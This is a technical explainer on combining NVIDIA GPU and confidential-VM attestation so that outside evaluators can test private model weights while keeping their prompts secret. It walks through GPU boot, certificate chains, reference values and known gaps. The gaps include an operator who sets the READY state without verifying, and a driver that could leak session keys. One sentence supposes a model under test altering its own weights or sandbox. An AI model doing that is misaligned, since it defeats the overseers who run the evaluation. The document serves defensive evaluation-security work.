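# Attesting NVIDIA GPUs together with confidential virtual machines for model evaluation

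## Why an outside test of private model weights needs a verifiable machine

An outside evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than its developer, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a university group. The evaluator usually sends the model a set of prompts and scores the answers. Often the evaluator wants to keep its prompts secret from the model's owner, because an owner who has them can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little. The owner, in turn, wants to keep its weights secret. These are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy could use them to run the model. Joint attestation of graphics processors (GPUs) and confidential virtual machines is one way to run the test while protecting both the prompts and the weights. The computer's chips first sign statements about what it is running,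 and the two parties then load their data onto it, where neither can see the other's.

The usual arrangements protect only one side. If the evaluator sends its prompts through the owner's public interface, the owner receives them in plain text. The owner can sign a contract or promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator can't check that it complies, and prompts can accidentally end up in a later training run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. If the owner instead gives the evaluator a copy of the weights, the prompts stay private, but the owner has handed over its main asset. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading developer's unencrypted weights just to protect a benchmark. Most of them work for Google or for OpenMined,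 which makes software for the kind of test they recommend, so they are not neutral about the remedy, but the problem is easy to confirm without relying on them.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are still several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution. That makes them too slow for a large model, which has to be protected by hardware instead.

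### The parts of the machine

A server that runs large models has a central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and usually several GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU has its own memory in the same package as the GPU chip; an NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes. The CPU and a GPU exchange commands and data over PCIe, a general-purpose connection. GPUs in the same server can also exchange data directly over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link. The driver, a program that runs on the CPU, controls the GPU. Firmware is low-level software that runs inside a device and starts before the operating system can use that device.

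Cloud customers rarely get direct access to a physical server. A program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory. So can the operator, meaning whoever controls the physical machine and its host software. In an evaluation, the operator may well be the model's owner. In a 2026 pilot, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on Google's own cloud.

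A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated place to run code that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that the CPU protects this way. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's works. A small security processor on the CPU die generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. Further hardware checks detect attempts to swap, remap or replay pages of memory. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off.

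This protection covers only the CPU and the memory it encrypts. That is enough for a disk or a network card, because software in the CVM can encrypt data before the device stores or transmits it. A GPU, however, has to compute on the data it receives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that code and data must end up in plaintext in the GPU's memory, and that a host administrator can freely read that memory over PCIe when the GPU is in its normal mode. If a CVM copies the weights to a GPU in this mode, the operator can read them.

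NVIDIA introduced confidential-computing (CC) mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* page now also lists the mode for Blackwell and Rubin. In CC mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing a protected region of GPU memory. The driver, which runs inside the CVM, and the GPU agree on session keys through a standard protocol called SPDM and encrypt the data that passes between them. Because the GPU can't access the CVM's private memory, the encrypted data passes through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can read. The weights are still in plaintext inside the GPU, behind a firewall and inside a sealed package.

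### A hash that matches and one that doesn't

All of this protects the evaluator only if the machine is actually in this state and runs the intended software. The evaluator is not on site, and the operator may have reasons to cheat.

Suppose the two parties have agreed on a small program that takes in the prompts, passes them to the model and sends back only the answers, encrypted for the evaluator. Each party runs the program file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length number. With SHA-384, the function AMD uses, the result is 96 hexadecimal digits. Both parties get the same number, beginning 3fa9c1 in this invented example, and it becomes the reference value. When the machine loads the program, it computes the hash again, and the result is called the measurement. If all 96 digits match the reference value, the machine loaded the agreed file.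 If an engineer at the model's owner had added one line that copies each prompt to a log, the altered file would have an unrelated hash, beginning, say, e07b52. The evaluator would see that the measurement didn't match and wouldn't send any prompts.

A dishonest operator could still load the altered program and report 3fa9c1. To prevent this, the chip includes the measurement in an attestation report and signs the report with a key that software on the host can't access. The key is rooted in a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the H100's fuses and destroys all other copies. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

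The operator could also run the altered program today and resend an honest report from yesterday. To prevent this, the evaluator first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip includes in what it signs, so yesterday's report would have the wrong nonce. The operator could instead obtain a good report from an honest machine and then have the evaluator connect to a different one. In the defence Trask and colleagues describe, the CVM generates a new key pair at boot and puts the public key in the report. The evaluator then encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

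A program or service called the verifier checks the signature and the certificates, confirms the nonce and compares each measurement with its reference value. Real machines have many measurements because many pieces of software load before the test program. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the general scheme, in which each layer measures the next one before starting it. Permanent code in the hardware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure the applications. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound. That layer and the secrets it holds are called the root of trust.

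A matching hash identifies the file the machine loaded but doesn't show that the file is trustworthy. A backdoored program also has a valid hash, and the verifier will pass it if that hash is in the list of reference values. Asad and colleagues put this as "identity, not behavior". To know what 3fa9c1 stands for, the evaluator needs the source code and a reproducible build, which anybody can repeat to get a bit-identical file and hence the same hash. This works for the test program and much of the operating system, but not for the CPU's microcode or most of the GPU's firmware, which the vendors keep closed. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its GPU firmware and driver in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, and a match with these values shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA issued.

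The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything, whether open or closed, that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Here it includes the CPU and GPU vendors' silicon and firmware, the CVM's operating system, the GPU driver and the test program.

The test program has to do more in an evaluation than in ordinary cloud use. Confidential computing was developed to protect one customer from one cloud company. Thijsman and colleagues observe that a standard CVM hides its contents from the host but that its design relies on everything inside being mutually trusted. In an evaluation, the owner's inference code is in the same CVM as the evaluator's prompts, and the hardware does not separate them. If the inference code can open a network connection, it can send the prompts to the owner even from a properly attested machine. The test program, which both parties have agreed on, has to prevent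 this, so both need to check its measurement before they upload anything.

### Load time and run time

The CPU takes its basic measurement when the virtual machine launches. The measurement covers the initial image, and nothing that happens later changes it. *PS-UIE* (2026), a paper on keeping CVMs intact after launch, notes, for example, that the guest system may later load kernel modules, start new services or map new executable code into memory. In the running example, the machine boots with the right program and the report shows 3fa9c1. An administrator then logs in through a remote shell that somebody left enabled and adds the logging line to the running system, but the launch measurement remains 3fa9c1.

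Asking for a new attestation report doesn't guarantee new measurements. A fresh nonce forces the device to make a new signature, but the measurements it signs may be as old as the last boot (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*). Some deployments have not offered even a new signature. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, found that Microsoft's Azure requested the report once, while the machine was loading, and then served a cached copy.

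A careful design would deal with the gap in two ways. The first is to load a system that can't change much, because it has no remote shell, no way to install software, and only narrow channels out. The launch measurement covers these restrictions too, so it is still a reasonably accurate description of the system hours later. The second is to have software inside the CVM record each component loaded after launch in a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM), an emulated security chip whose registers can be added to but not overwritten. The recording software then becomes part of the TCB, and it catches only the kinds of events its developers thought to record.

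The attestation available to users today varies in how much it covers. Thijsman and colleagues divide CVM attestation into four levels: the physical platform, its firmware, the guest's kernel, and the services and applications on top. They write that the most basic deployed attestations concentrate on the platform and the firmware. The test program and the software that serves the model are both applications, so they fall outside that focus.

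A launch measurement can't detect a model under test trying to alter its own weights or sandbox, or halt the machine in response. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once, but that would take additional software that kept re-measuring the system and had the power to stop it.

### Which attacks the design is meant to stop

A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand. The one for GPU confidential computing extends the CPU's. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices. The attacker may also watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, reach the GPU through the server's remote-management controller, or detach it from one CVM and give it to another. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure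 AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also lists the replay of recorded data, a return to older software versions, and "basic physical attacks" as threats to defend against.

Denial of service is out of scope. Cryptography can't stop an owner who runs the server from aborting a test at any point, though this doesn't let the owner read it. Sophisticated physical attacks are also out of scope, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues think would very probably ruin the chip. AMD also excludes side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from timing or shared caches. Users alone are responsible for bugs in the software inside the CVM, and those bugs matter for the GPU too, because the CVM has full authority to configure it.

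The lists don't fully settle which physical attacks count as "basic". One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to prevent interposers, which are probes fitted between a chip and its bus, from leaking data from PCIe or main memory. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's threat model excludes interposers on the memory bus, and researchers have since built working ones. A machine with an AMD CPU and NVIDIA GPUs therefore can't offer a stronger guarantee against these interposers than the CPU does. NVLink traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted when eight Hopper GPUs serve one CVM, though Blackwell encrypts it.

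### What the evaluator wants shown

Before it sends its prompts and relies on the score, the evaluator wants evidence of four things.

1. The chips are genuine and in CC mode. This takes a signature that leads back to Intel or AMD for the CPU and another that leads back to NVIDIA for each GPU. Checking them together, for one verdict on the whole machine, is composite attestation. The exact mode matters, since NVIDIA also has a developer variant that keeps the encryption on but reopens the performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the GPU is doing.

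2. The machine loaded the agreed software, from the firmware up to the test program, and that software leaves no way to replace it afterwards.

3. The prompts went only to that machine. The key in the CPU's report ties the evaluator's connection to one CVM. That CVM then has to pass the prompts only to GPUs it has checked, and the agreed software has to keep them from leaving by any other route.

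4. The weights under test are the weights in question. Trask and colleagues recall a case in which one leading developer tried 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. An owner could do the same here, with every signature in order, by loading a variant it never means to release. The weights usually arrive after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them. The agreed software can hash them as they come in and give the evaluator the result, but for private weights there is no public reference value to compare it with. The owner would have to commit to a hash in advance, and somebody would still have to show that the product the public uses runs on the same file.

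## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and firmware

The GPU's attestation report should show whether the chip is a genuine NVIDIA part, whether it started with NVIDIA's own firmware, and whether CC mode is on. Outsiders can't observe most of the steps that lead to the report because they happen inside the chip, so the source of each part of the public account matters.

NVIDIA's white papers, slides and developer forum answers describe how its engineers intend the system to work. The main outside account is a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, first posted in 2025. They modified NVIDIA's kernel driver, whose source code is public, to log its exchanges with an H100, and compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents. They directly observed the messages between driver and GPU, the certificates and the contents of the report. They couldn't observe the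 processors inside the chip, so like everyone else they rely on NVIDIA's descriptions of those. They used one server and two driver versions, so newer releases may differ in detail.

### From reset to a running GPU

The operator decides whether the GPU starts in CC mode, even though CC mode is meant to keep the operator out. The host, or the server's remote-management controller, writes the setting to a memory chip on the GPU board, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the slides of a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk, describes two safeguards. The attestation report records the mode, and the mode can't change without a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory and keys. An operator can therefore start the GPU in the wrong mode and go unnoticed if nobody checks the report, but can't turn CC mode off during a test and still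 find the weights in memory. Nertney adds that a lock blocks access to the memory until the wipe is complete.

Three small processors on the H100 chip take part in start-up: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). Some boards also have a controller outside the GPU chip, called the external root of trust. In the start-up order, the external controller comes first if there is one, followed by FSP, GSP and SEC2, according to a respondent in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer.

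The external controller is a Microchip CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that holds the board's firmware, including any updates to it, and checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP runs it. The FSP's boot ROM, permanent code in the silicon, then checks the same firmware again. The engineer on the forum regards the external controller as the real start of the chain because it acts first. On a board without one, only the boot ROM checks the firmware. When present, the controller can also produce its own attestation report, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* include a flag that indicates to software whether such a report exists.

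The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host's CPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. The driver runs inside the CVM, and NVIDIA ships the next two pieces of firmware, GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, in the driver package. GSP-FMC is a small first stage. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as First Mutable Code, meaning the first code that is not in ROM, while the Linux documentation expands it as Falcon Microcontroller. GSP-RM, the Resource Manager, then initialises the GPU and manages its resources.

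The handover goes as follows:

1. The driver places both images in ordinary, unprotected system memory. It sends the FSP a message with the address of GSP-FMC, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.
2. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies the signature and starts it.
3. GSP-FMC reserves some GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, checks that image in turn and starts it.

Only the first step is visible from outside the GPU. The host can tamper with the images while they are in shared memory, but the order of the steps suggests that each check runs on the copy inside the GPU. If so, a tampered image fails its check, and swapping the image in shared memory afterward has no effect.

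The driver supplies the public key together with the signature. A signature proves nothing if the sender can also choose the key, so the FSP must compare the key with something fixed in the chip, presumably a hash in its ROM or fuses. Neither Gu and colleagues nor the Linux kernel documentation describes that comparison.

The driver and the GSP next open an SPDM session. They run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read, and derive from that secret all the keys that later protect their traffic. Gu and colleagues place the exchange before the launch of GSP-RM in one passage and after it in another. Either way, it happens before anyone has verified the GPU's report.

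SEC2, which verifies and decrypts commands and data from the CVM, starts last on the H100. According to the forum answer, the GSP starts it, but Gu and colleagues couldn't observe this step because it happens entirely inside the GPU. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the chain began with SEC2's boot ROM. The Linux kernel documentation describes a newer route for both Hopper and Blackwell, which goes through the FSP and doesn't involve SEC2. However, Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start the GSP through SEC2 from Blackwell onwards. Perhaps different Blackwell products take different routes. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, NVIDIA answered a question about SEC2's workflow by saying that this is an internal name and "we do not document these further".

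### Three answers on who signs

The sources also disagree on which processor produces and signs the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in their talk that the FSP does this, while NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues lean towards the patents' account and add that only SEC2 can read the chip's identity key. The engineer in the forum thread instead says that the GSP runs two separate partitions, one that handles SPDM messages and one that signs them.

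Gu and colleagues think the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary, and they suspect that NVIDIA moved the function as the design evolved. That is reasonable as long as all the firmware is sound. If somebody found a flaw in GSP-RM, which takes commands from the driver throughout a session, it would matter a great deal whether code running on the GSP can reach the signing key, because an attacker with that key can sign any report. Outsiders can't currently determine this from public documents.

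### The keys and the five certificates

NVIDIA burns a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, the Device Identity Key, into each H100's fuses. This key signs a certificate for a second key, the Attestation Key, which signs the attestation reports.

The GPU doesn't store the Attestation Key permanently. Nertney explains that the chip regenerates it at every full reset by a deterministic method, and Gu and colleagues describe the ingredients as the fused secret and certain firmware measurements. In symbols,

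*AK = f(s, m)*

where *s* is the secret in the fuses, *m* stands for the measurements and *f* is a one-way function. The same chip with the same firmware arrives at the same key after each reset. If one byte of the measured firmware changes, *m* changes and the chip derives an unrelated key. The signature therefore depends on which firmware the GPU started with as well as on which chip it is. If an attacker steals the Attestation Key by exploiting a flawed release, the GPU gets a new key once it runs the repaired one, though the stolen key still matches its old certificate. The public accounts don't specify which pieces of firmware go into *m*.

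A verifier needs a reason to believe that the Device Identity Key belongs to an NVIDIA chip, and this comes from a chain of five certificates. From the top down, they are:

1. the Root Certificate, which NVIDIA signs with its own root key;
2. the Model Certificate;
3. the Provisioner Certificate, for the authority that certifies individual chips;
4. the Device Identity Certificate, which holds the public half of this one chip's identity key;
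5. the Attestation Certificate, which holds the public half of the Attestation Key.

Gu and colleagues extracted the certificate chain from a running system. The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the first three. A compromised driver could supply a forged root certificate with a false chain below it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses a copy it already has.

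The verifier must also check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of these certificates, for instance because somebody extracted a chip's key. It queries NVIDIA's revocation service using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A verifier without a network connection can use a stored list, but NVIDIA warns in its introduction to H100 confidential computing that stored revocation data may be stale. This is awkward for an evaluation, where the test program blocks most network traffic so that the prompts can't get out. Because the certificates contain no secrets, the simplest solution is probably for the CVM to send them to the evaluator, which can query the service from its own computer.

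### What the report contains

The report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash, its size and a code for the measurement type. Another block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the board's flash memory. While the GPU runs, the measurements are stored in hardware registers that firmware can extend. Extending a register hashes the new value together with the old one, so a component can't erase its measurement once it has been recorded.

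Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the groups of measurements, with examples:

| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Factory settings | Fuses that control debugging, revoke old microcode and enable CC features |
| Firmware in the board's flash memory | Signatures of the VBIOS firmware, tables for initialising the device |
| Firmware from the driver package | Signatures of the microcode for the security processors |
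| Settings made at start-up | PCIe firewalls, state of the debug interfaces |
| Settings made at run time | Production or development policy, isolation between TEEs |
| Engine state | Values that drivers and other software program |
| Plain-text information | Driver and VBIOS versions, size of secure memory, event log |

The groups don't include the user's GPU code or the model's weights. The CVM loads both later, so an evaluator can't determine from the GPU's report which model the chip is running.

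Some of these values can change after start-up, and software in the CVM can request a new report at any time. A second report can therefore reveal a changed setting, which a CPU's launch measurement can't do. In *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a respondent recommends requesting new reports occasionally from inside the CVM while the workload is running.

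The evaluator should check the recorded mode carefully, because the developer variant of CC mode gives up some protection. NVIDIA's documents disagree on how much. Nertney describes it as full CC mode except for the data paths that developer tools need, with encryption still active. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state in their slides that the protections are off and that the driver only follows the same paths as in CC mode. NVIDIA's introduction also describes the mode as having "security protections disabled". An evaluator has no reason to accept this mode under either description.

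### Comparing the report with NVIDIA's reference values

The verifier first checks the report's signature against the Attestation Certificate. It then reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers and downloads the two matching Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) from NVIDIA's RIM service. Each RIM file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also completes with a stored root certificate. After this, the verifier compiles the permitted values from both files and compares them with the measurements in the report. Gu and colleagues found that if they don't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

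This comparison detects altered firmware but not outdated firmware. The verifier fetches the reference values for whichever firmware version the report lists, so an old release with a known flaw will match its own RIM file. Outdated firmware is rejected only if NVIDIA revokes the old RIM file or the evaluator sets a minimum version. An operator who wants to exploit an old flaw has a reason to install the old release, so it is safer for the evaluator to fix the accepted versions before the test than to wait for a revocation.

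NVIDIA's tools can run these checks with a local verifier inside the CVM, or the CVM can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the result. Nertney sets out the remote procedure in 30 steps, some of which affect how much an evaluator should trust a pass. After the comparison, the service applies a policy under which the verifier's owner may accept a GPU even if some measurements don't match. The evaluator therefore needs to know which policy was in force, because a pass can mean either that everything matched or that the owner judged the differences harmless.

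To show that its evidence is fresh, the GPU includes in the signed evidence a random nonce of at least 128 bits, which NVIDIA's software generates. In the 2023 design, the remote service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same device, but only if the repeat reaches the same server instance. More importantly, when software in the CVM picks the nonce, only that software can verify that the evidence is fresh. A remote evaluator therefore has to either supply the nonce or trust the software that picked it.

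### The READY state

The host selects CC mode before the GPU starts, and the driver and GPU agree on session keys before attestation. Nertney and Mandakolathur place key agreement in step 5 and attestation in step 6, and in step 7 the GPU may run CUDA programs. Gu and colleagues also place the SPDM session before attestation. The common description of the GPU withholding its session keys until attestation succeeds is therefore wrong if taken literally. NVIDIA encourages this view on the front page of its attestation services, where it calls attestation "the gatekeeper that verifies hardware integrity before allowing confidential computing modes", which is also wrong if taken literally.

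It makes sense to set up the session before the GPU sends its report. When the report arrives over an existing session, the driver can tell that it comes from the GPU that shares its keys, not from another GPU that would pass the check. The GPU also can't make its keys conditional on a successful check, because software outside the GPU performs the check.

A GPU in CC mode doesn't accept workloads until software switches it to the READY state. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's current attestation software, a successful attestation doesn't set READY automatically, so the user or the software that manages the machine has to do it. Gu and colleagues likewise write that after the checks, the user "can choose" to make the transition. Anyone with administrator rights in the CVM can make it with a single command, `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA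 programs can run only after attestation has completed successfully, but that is true only if the software in the CVM enforces it. None of these documents describes the GPU requiring proof that a verifier has run.

Google Cloud instructs users of its confidential GPU machines to query whether CC mode is on, and then set the GPU to READY after each reboot. The query prints a status line but doesn't compare measurements or check certificates, so a user who follows only these steps has a working GPU but no attestation.

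Suppose the model's owner builds the CVM image with a start-up script that sets READY without running a verifier. The GPU might be in developer mode, or it might run firmware that NVIDIA has since revoked. The session keys would still exist, the traffic across PCIe would be encrypted, and the model would answer prompts normally, so the evaluator could not detect the problem from outside. In the worst case, nobody has established what the device at the other end of the session is, and whoever controls it could read the prompts, even though encryption protects them from everyone else.

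The evaluator therefore can't treat READY as evidence, but it can get evidence in two ways. It can require the agreed CVM image to include a verifier, a strict policy and a script that sets READY only after verification passes, and then check that the CPU's measurement matches that image. Or it can send its own nonce, receive the GPU's signed report and certificates, and check them itself. The second way still relies on the software in the CVM to send the prompts to the GPU that produced the report. Either way, the CPU's report has to cover the software that communicates with the GPU, including the kernel driver.

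A running session is fairly hard to tamper with unnoticed. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its operations guide that the session keys disappear if the driver shuts down, and that the GPU won't open a new session without a reset that wipes it. NVIDIA therefore advises users to keep the driver loaded at all times. If someone sets the ready state back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine. These rules protect the previous session's data but don't check the next session, so the verifier has to run again after every reset.

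### What a matching report leaves open

If every check succeeds with the evaluator's own nonce and versions it chose in advance, the evaluator knows that a chip with an identity key certified by NVIDIA signed the report recently, that NVIDIA had not revoked the chip's certificate, and that the measured firmware and settings match what NVIDIA published for that release. This gives strong protection against an operator who flashes modified firmware or quietly leaves CC mode off.

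Attestation doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws. NVIDIA's signature identifies who issued the code, but signed code can still contain mistakes. NVIDIA builds firmware revocation into its GPUs because a signed release may later turn out to be unsafe. Until someone finds the flaw, a vulnerable GPU produces the same measurements as a sound one running the same release.

The measurements record how the firmware configured the chip, but they don't show whether the configuration has the intended effect. Gu and colleagues tested one such effect. In normal mode, the host can read and change the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window on the PCIe connection. In CC mode, a firewall should close most of that window. They wrote a program that read the whole window, four bytes at a time, in both modes. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned actual values. With it on, 99.78%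 returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes and only 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, returned actual values. The firewall clearly works, at least against reading. But the purpose of most registers is not public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the 1,042 exposed fields are harmless, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them.

Outsiders can't easily check the firmware for flaws. NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but the firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is closed, as are two large pieces of software that run in the CVM, the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver. Nertney writes that NVIDIA has encrypted its firmware since the T4, a GPU two generations before the H100, to make it harder for attackers to search for vulnerabilities. The encryption also hinders researchers who would report what they found.

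For the same reason, nobody outside NVIDIA can make a reproducible build of this firmware. The measurement in the report and the value in the RIM file both come from a binary that NVIDIA compiled from source code the evaluator has never seen. If NVIDIA shipped a release with a backdoor, by choice or under government pressure, the reference values would be computed from the backdoored firmware and the report would match them.

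NVIDIA certifies the chips, writes and signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. If the evaluator uses the remote service, NVIDIA also delivers the verdict. An evaluator that runs the verifier on its own computer produces the verdict itself but still relies on NVIDIA for the rest.

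## Joining the GPU and CPU attestations into one verdict

For each release, NVIDIA publishes one file of reference values for the VBIOS and another for what it calls the driver. A match with the second file doesn't verify the kernel driver, the program inside the CVM that controls the GPU and holds its session keys. In a forum thread from February 2025, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel driver loaded. A respondent explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

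The GPU can only measure what runs inside it, so it cannot measure the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU. A malicious driver could copy the session keys into memory that the host can read, and the operator could then decrypt everything that crosses PCIe. The GPU's certificates, nonce and measurements would still pass verification. The CPU's measurements therefore have to cover the driver.

Google uses the word "driver" for the software that controls the GPU, which NVIDIA's driver file does not check. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* says that the field cc_mode is ON when the GPU's confidential features are active, but that it "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device". An evaluator who relied on this field alone would have no check on the chip, so neither the field nor NVIDIA's driver file is enough by itself.

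The CPU attestation also has to identify the workload, because the GPU's measurements don't show which process, container or model is running. In another forum thread, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user asked whether the GPU's report could provide this information.

### From the guest's firmware to the container

Intel's quote has separate fields for the stages of a CVM's start, listed in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. MRTD is the hash of the CVM's initial contents, which on an ordinary Linux guest means its virtual firmware. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start empty, and software extends them as the machine boots, typically with hashes of the kernel, its command line, and the initramfs,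 a small temporary file system that the kernel uses before it mounts the main disk. AMD's report has a single launch measurement instead. The usual set-up places hashes of the same three items in the firmware's memory before launch, so the measurement covers them too.

On either processor, these measurements don't cover the main disk, which normally holds the NVIDIA driver and the program that serves the model. An operator could boot the agreed kernel with an edited disk and still get the expected launch measurement. A Linux feature called dm-verity prevents this. Whoever builds the image computes a tree of hashes over the disk's blocks and puts the top hash on the kernel's command line. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it and rejects altered blocks. Since the CPU's report covers the command line, it also covers the whole disk through that hash.

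*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a different solution. The authors' company, Manifold Labs, rents out GPU servers owned by anonymous operators, so it has to assume that the operator is hostile. For each server, it copies a base image with the NVIDIA driver installed and encrypts the copy with a random key. It also calculates in advance which TDX measurements the boot files should produce. When the CVM starts, an agent in the initramfs sends a quote and receives the disk key only if the measurements match. An operator without the key can't put code of its choice on the disk. Encryption alone may not detect damaged blocks, though, so an evaluator would still want dm-verity or something like it.

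With dm-verity, the chain looks like this on an Intel machine:

| Layer | What measures it | Where the evaluator finds the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guest firmware | Intel's TDX module, at launch | MRTD |
| Kernel, initramfs, command line | The firmware and boot loader | Runtime registers |
| Main disk, including the kernel driver | The kernel, block by block | Top hash on the measured command line |
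| Containers | Agreed software in the CVM | A runtime register or the quote's user-data field |
| GPU firmware from the driver package | The GPU, as it loads | The GPU's report |

Containers, packaged programs that share one kernel, need their own row because they often arrive after launch. Confidential AI sells a version of Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers on many machines, in which each CVM hosts several groups of containers. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two groups in the same CVM have the same launch attestation even if they run different programs, so without a further check either could fetch the other's secrets. Confidential AI's broker therefore ties each key to the hash of a container image and to the arguments that start it. The arguments matter in an evaluation because a single option could turn on request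 logging or point an unmodified server program at a different model.

The container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* avoids the sharing by starting each group in its own measured CVM. The evidence also covers the workload and a policy that limits what the guest may run.

In June 2026, NVIDIA updated a guide for companies that want to run proprietary models on somebody else's servers. Its *Architecture Summary* requires anything with access to plaintext weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. The example set-up in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has the driver only in the CVM, with no remote login and no root shell. In that guide, however, the model provider builds the image, and the design defends only against the operator. An evaluator also has to defend its prompts against the model provider, so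 it can't accept the provider's image without reviewing it.

### Who checks, and who signs

An evaluator can have the two reports checked in several ways. All of them rely on the chip makers' hardware and on NVIDIA's reference values, but they differ in who else the evaluator has to trust.

| Arrangement | Who checks the CPU's quote | Who checks the GPU's report | Who signs the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
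| Verifier inside the CVM | The evaluator | Agreed software in the CVM | Nobody separately; the CPU's quote covers the verifier's code |
| NVIDIA's remote service | The evaluator, as a separate step | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, for the GPU only |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | NVIDIA, unless the user sets up a local verifier | Intel, with NVIDIA's signed result inside |
| IETF draft profile on Azure | The service that issues the token | NVIDIA's verifier | The service that issues the token |

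If the verifier runs inside the CVM, the evaluator doesn't need to see the GPU's report. It can infer from the image's hash that the GPU passed, because the agreed software would have stopped if the GPU had failed. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large models on a TDX machine with an H100, also treats the link to the GPU as untrusted and requires the CVM to obtain the GPU's attestation itself. The evaluator has to trust the agreed image, which it can inspect. However, the CVM needs NVIDIA's reference files as well as its revocation data, despite the limits on network traffic.

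NVIDIA's remote service returns a signed token about the GPU. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, a design walk-through by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, describes the service as receiving only the GPU's evidence. This and other detailed accounts contradict a less detailed post on NVIDIA's developer blog, which describes the service as checking the GPU's report combined with the CPU's measurements. Even if the post were right, somebody else would have to check the CVM image's hash, because NVIDIA has no reference value for an image that two other organisations built for one test.

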